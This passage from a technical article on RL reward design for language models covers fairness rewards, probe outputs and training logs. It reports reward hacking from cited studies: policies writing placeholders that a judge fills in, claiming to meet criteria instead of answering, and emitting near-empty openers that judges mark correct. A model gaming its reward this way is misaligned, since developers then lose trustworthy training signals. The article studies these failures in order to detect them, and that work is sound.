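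This reward is always defined, and it rewards content to the extent that the reward model does. A vague answer gets two low scores instead of an empty list of differences. But averaging doesn't penalise the gap between the scores. An answer that scores 9 under one prompt and 3 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

Demir and colleagues therefore propose two further methods that penalise a gap directly. In the simpler one, code samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares the groups' average rewards. If one average is higher, a correction lowers that group's rewards and raises the other's. If the averages are equal, the correction is zero for every answer, as a neutral reward should be, and the ordinary quality rewards still favour substance. The more complex version compares the groups under the same prompt, because a reward model's scores under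 two different prompts may not be on the same scale.

The researchers report that their methods reduced differences between groups while preserving answer quality. The methods suit pairs in which the demographic detail shouldn't matter, and the researchers labelled their prompts accordingly. In the swimmers' case, some differences are reasonable. Advice to see a doctor about heart trouble might score well for a 70-year-old and less well for a 30-year-old, so symmetrization would discourage a difference the original judge would accept.

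### Padding, judge calls and weights

Any reward for content encourages padding. Ryu and colleagues' coverage reward nearly quadrupled the length of the answers. Capping the reward helps, because if the designer lists five points, a policy that has covered them all gains nothing by adding a sixth. But the cap also gives the policy no reason to mention anything useful that the designer forgot.

Checking content takes more computation than comparing two answers once. For a group of eight pairs, the comparison judge runs eight times, and a substance judge that reads each answer separately adds 16 runs. Checking claims one by one takes even more computation. The factuality checker that Chen and colleagues started from took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds, but needed 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone, as many as they used to update the policy.

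Every added term also needs a weight, and a larger weight isn't always better. Stoianov and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for looking up the relevant documents. The share of flagged answers fell from 32.5% to 26.7% with a weight of 0.2, but only to 30.7% with a weight of 0.4. The total reward was capped at 1, so a larger bonus let the agent reach the maximum with less accurate answers.

The measure of substance can be a poor guide. In another version, Stoianov and colleagues replaced coverage mainly with a score for following the structure and tone of good staff replies. A judge that compared the answers with those templates preferred this version to the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. But in a trial with real customers, this version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the final version.

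A substance judge also has to recognise when a short answer is right. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness judge gives a refusal one of its lowest scores, which suits requests for political arguments but not requests for help with something dangerous.

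## Test the reward before and during training

The neutral reward, the sorting step and the substance reward all depend on a judge following its prompt. A designer can check much of this before training by scoring some obviously bad outputs. Other faults appear only after training has changed the policy, so the designer also needs to log a few numbers and read some outputs during the run.

### Score bad outputs before training

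A probe is a deliberately poor output that the designer scores with the code that will compute the training reward. A basic set contains blank text, a refusal, a one-line answer, a hedge that fits any question, a copy of the input and an unfilled template. None of these should score higher than an ordinary good answer. The set also needs some good outputs, because a change that stops blank answers from scoring well can also lower the reward for real agreement.

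The numbers in the table below are invented to show what the results might look like for the swimmers. The last column uses the three-way sorting of empty lists. Pairs labelled "agree" get 1, pairs labelled "nothing to compare" get 0.6, and the result is multiplied by a substance score.

| Pair of answers | Judge's list | c = 1 | c = 0.6 for every empty list | Sorted lists × substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
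| **Good:** full plans | 4 differences, 3 acceptable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Good:** the same full plan for both | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Blank text | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "Take lessons at your local pool" | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| "It depends, so ask an instructor" | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Copy of the two prompts | 1 difference, acceptable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
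| "[Insert swimming plan]" | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "This plan covers everything a beginner needs" | Empty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

With c = 1, every poor pair scores higher than the ordinary good one. Setting c to 0.6 fixes this for all the poor pairs except the copied prompts. The copied prompts differ only in the swimmer's age, so the judge lists one difference and accepts it, and c has no effect.

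In the last column no poor pair scores highest, but the template and the boast at the bottom still score far too high. The substance judge credited each with advice it doesn't contain, and both mistakes have happened in real training runs.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the template problem in a model trained to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to write placeholders such as "... your answer here ...". The judge had the abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this idea matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

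The boast comes from a run in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The policy answered science questions, and a judge marked the answers against a list of criteria. The policy increasingly wrote that its answer was factual and clearly labelled and that it met the criteria, instead of giving the derivation the question asked for. By training step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge marked the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for these claims, the run's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a run that started from a differently prepared model barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

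A designer can make more realistic probes by introducing faults into real answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model is asked to rewrite a response with a chosen fault while keeping it natural, then to mark the result against each item on a checklist.

### Try the probes on many prompts

A judge can reject a probe on one kind of prompt and accept it on another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) began testing probes after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to openers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct, even though it had the right answers to check them against.

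The researchers then tried ten near-empty replies on a range of judges. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a reply of one blank space as a correct answer to questions on mixed subjects, but accepted it for 57.7% of competition problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o accepted it for 29.0% of the same problems and LLaMA3-70B for 92.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be less prone to this error, but a designer should still run every probe on every kind of prompt in the training data.

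If a probe scores too well, the designer can change the formula or improve the judge. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. Judges trained on the enlarged set accepted almost none of the ten probes. The researchers had kept the probes out of the training data, so the judges had not memorised them.

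Other changes that sound helpful can make a judge worse. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of probes it accepted on school mathematics problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The whole set of probes is therefore worth rerunning after every change to the judge.

Salimi and colleagues did this with 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled, including exploits from earlier training runs. Of the ideas their first judge accepted, 15% were bad (a precision of 0.85). The final version, in which two models debate and a third decides, accepted no bad ideas in five runs, but it rejected 70% of the good ones, compared with 51% for the first judge. Judging by the published scores, it accepted only about 17 ideas per run, so its perfect precision is based on a small sample.

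### Which exploit will come first

A probe is more dangerous if the policy already writes something like it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this by training a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges. They first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of junk reply, such as a lone opening brace, at different rates. They then calculated each kind's "exposure", which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

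The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the junk reply with the highest exposure emerged first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right reply in 6 runs, and the model's own rate in 2. The judge's general accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one run.

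Suppose the swimmers' policy writes 256 pairs of answers per training step. If 2% of the pairs are hedges and the judge returns an empty list for 90% of these, about 4.6 hedged pairs per step receive the maximum reward under c = 1. If the policy leaves both answers blank once in 10,000 pairs, a blank pair receives the maximum reward about once every 40 steps. The designer should expect hedging first, even though the judge is more likely to return an empty list for blank text.

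Lyu and colleagues estimated these rates by sampling 4,000 replies from the starting model for each set of problems. In their main runs, no junk reply took hold within 300 steps if it initially earned fewer than about two rewards per step. That limit will differ in other set-ups, and in some additional runs a reply that began below it took over after another exploit had become common. So low exposure isn't a good reason to leave a failed probe unfixed.

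The exploits appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted junk reply was often the only one in its group to get any reward and so got a large advantage. For the fairness reward, the equivalent is a prompt where the policy's real attempts score badly, such as the job prompts.

### What to log during training

Four numbers, recorded at every training step, cover most of what can go wrong with empty lists:

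- the share of samples with an empty list;
- the same share for short, medium and long outputs separately;
- the mean reward with and without the empty samples;
- the share of groups in which every sample gets the same reward.

Splitting the share of empty lists by answer length shows whether the policy is shortening its answers. Suppose the judge returns an empty list of differences for 80% of short pairs and 10% of long ones. If short pairs grow from 10% to 60% of all pairs, the overall share of empty lists rises from 17% to 52%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. If the rate rises among long pairs too, the policy is either hedging or treating people more alike.

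Comparing the two means shows where a rise in reward comes from. In the earlier example with c = 1 and q = 0.6, cutting answers from ten points to two raises the mean reward from 0.64 to 0.86, while the mean without empty samples stays at 0.60, so all of the apparent progress comes from empty lists. If the code gives empty samples the mean of the scored ones, the two means are always equal, and the designer has to rely on the empty share instead.

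*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how often rewards are identical. The group-level uniformity rate is the last number on the list above, which He and colleagues call the advantage collapse rate. The response-level tie rate is the share of sample pairs in a group that have the same reward, averaged over groups. If six samples out of eight earn 0.8 and the others earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform. The tie rate can therefore reveal a loss of variety in the rewards before whole groups become uniform.

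A neutral reward inflates the tie rate. In the earlier group of eight, the six scored samples form 15 pairs, and one of them ties (7%). Once the code gives the two empty samples a reward of 0.6, six of the 28 pairs in the full group tie (21%). It is better to calculate the tie rate from scored samples only.

Both rates also depend on how the judge works. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. When the judge marked one criterion at a time, the uniformity rate was usually between 3% and 14%. In one set-up with a small judge, marking all the criteria in a single call raised the rate from 2.6% to 33.8%. A rate of 30% may be normal for one judge and alarming for another, so the designer should compare it with the rate at the start of the same run.

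### How to read the log

The log is much more useful alongside a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward, such as ratings of answers to held-out prompts. The interpretations in this table follow from the arithmetic and cases described earlier, and nobody seems to have tested them as a set.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empty share rises, length falls, quality falls | Avoidance by saying less | Whether c is above the mean reward of scored samples |
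| Empty share rises, length and quality hold steady | Real agreement | Whether the judge still finds several shared points |
| Empty share rises, length holds steady, quality falls | Hedging or stock advice | A sample of long answers with empty lists |
| Empty share falls, acceptable differences per pair rise | Trivial differences | Whether c is too low |
| Empty share jumps within a few steps | A fault in the judge or the code that reads its replies | The judge's raw replies |
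| Uniform groups become more common, empty share holds steady | The policy's answers are converging, or the judge can't tell them apart | Whether a stronger judge separates them |

A different judge should measure quality, because the training judge will probably repeat its mistakes. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. They also had three stronger models mark answers to held-out questions, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs the training reward rose while the held-out score fell. With only one run per judge, chance may have affected the size of the gap.

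Part of the reason was "vacuous credit", or credit for content absent from the answer. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model wrote only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting some criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave credit only 11 percentage points less often when the required content was deleted than when general statements were.

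The designer of the swimmers' reward could run the same test on pairs labelled "agree". If a model deletes all the specific advice, such as the breathing drills and the schedule, and leaves only the encouragement, the label should change to "nothing to compare".

Numbers alone may not reveal an unexpected exploit, so someone also has to read the outputs. In the run with placeholders, the average reward stayed near zero until about epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose sharply to nearly 1.0 by epoch 11. On a chart, this looks like a model that has learned its task. Salimi and colleagues discovered the exploit by reading samples that had earned a reward of 1. A sudden rise in reward is a good reason to stop and read some of the highest-scoring outputs, along with a random selection of those with empty lists.

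### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these checks can show how much of a policy's behaviour is due to c. Measuring that would take the missing experiment described earlier, in which the training runs differ only in c. The runs could use c = 0.5 as well as 1, 0 and the mean of the scored samples for the same prompt. They should not include a substance reward, because it could hide the effect of c.

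Dr. GRPO would suit this experiment better than ordinary GRPO, in which c also changes the size of the updates for scored samples.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the reward for a different special case, invalid outputs. It compares six rewards for a model that writes process models (formal descriptions of workflows), and some give invalid outputs −1 while others give them 0. Two of the six are mathematically identical but have separate code, so any difference in their results must come from the code or from chance. The experiment on c could include a similar control, because under Dr. GRPO, masking the empty samples should have the same effect as giving them the mean reward of the group's scored samples, provided the code averages the loss over the same number of samples.

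Each value of c needs several runs with different random seeds. With three runs at c = 1 and three with the neutral reward, answers would end up shorter in every c = 1 run than in every neutral run one time in 20 by chance. With five runs of each, this would happen one time in 252.

The main outcomes would be answer length, the share of empty lists, and ratings of usefulness and fairness from people who don't know which run produced which answer. The researchers should record their predictions before training, as Lyu and colleagues did. The earlier table of options for the empty case gives a prediction for each value of c.

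A run with c = 1 might show no effect only because the starting model almost never gives vague answers, so training has little to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues had this problem with junk replies. Only 19 of 174,760 replies from their original model were any of the 14 kinds of junk, and without the extra fine-tuning no exploit appeared within 300 steps. Hedging is probably much more common in ordinary chat models, but the researchers should measure it first. If it is too rare, they could fine-tune the starting model on a few vague answers and use that same model for every run.

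If answers shorten by the same amount at every value of c, the empty-case reward isn't the cause. More likely, short answers get a higher q.
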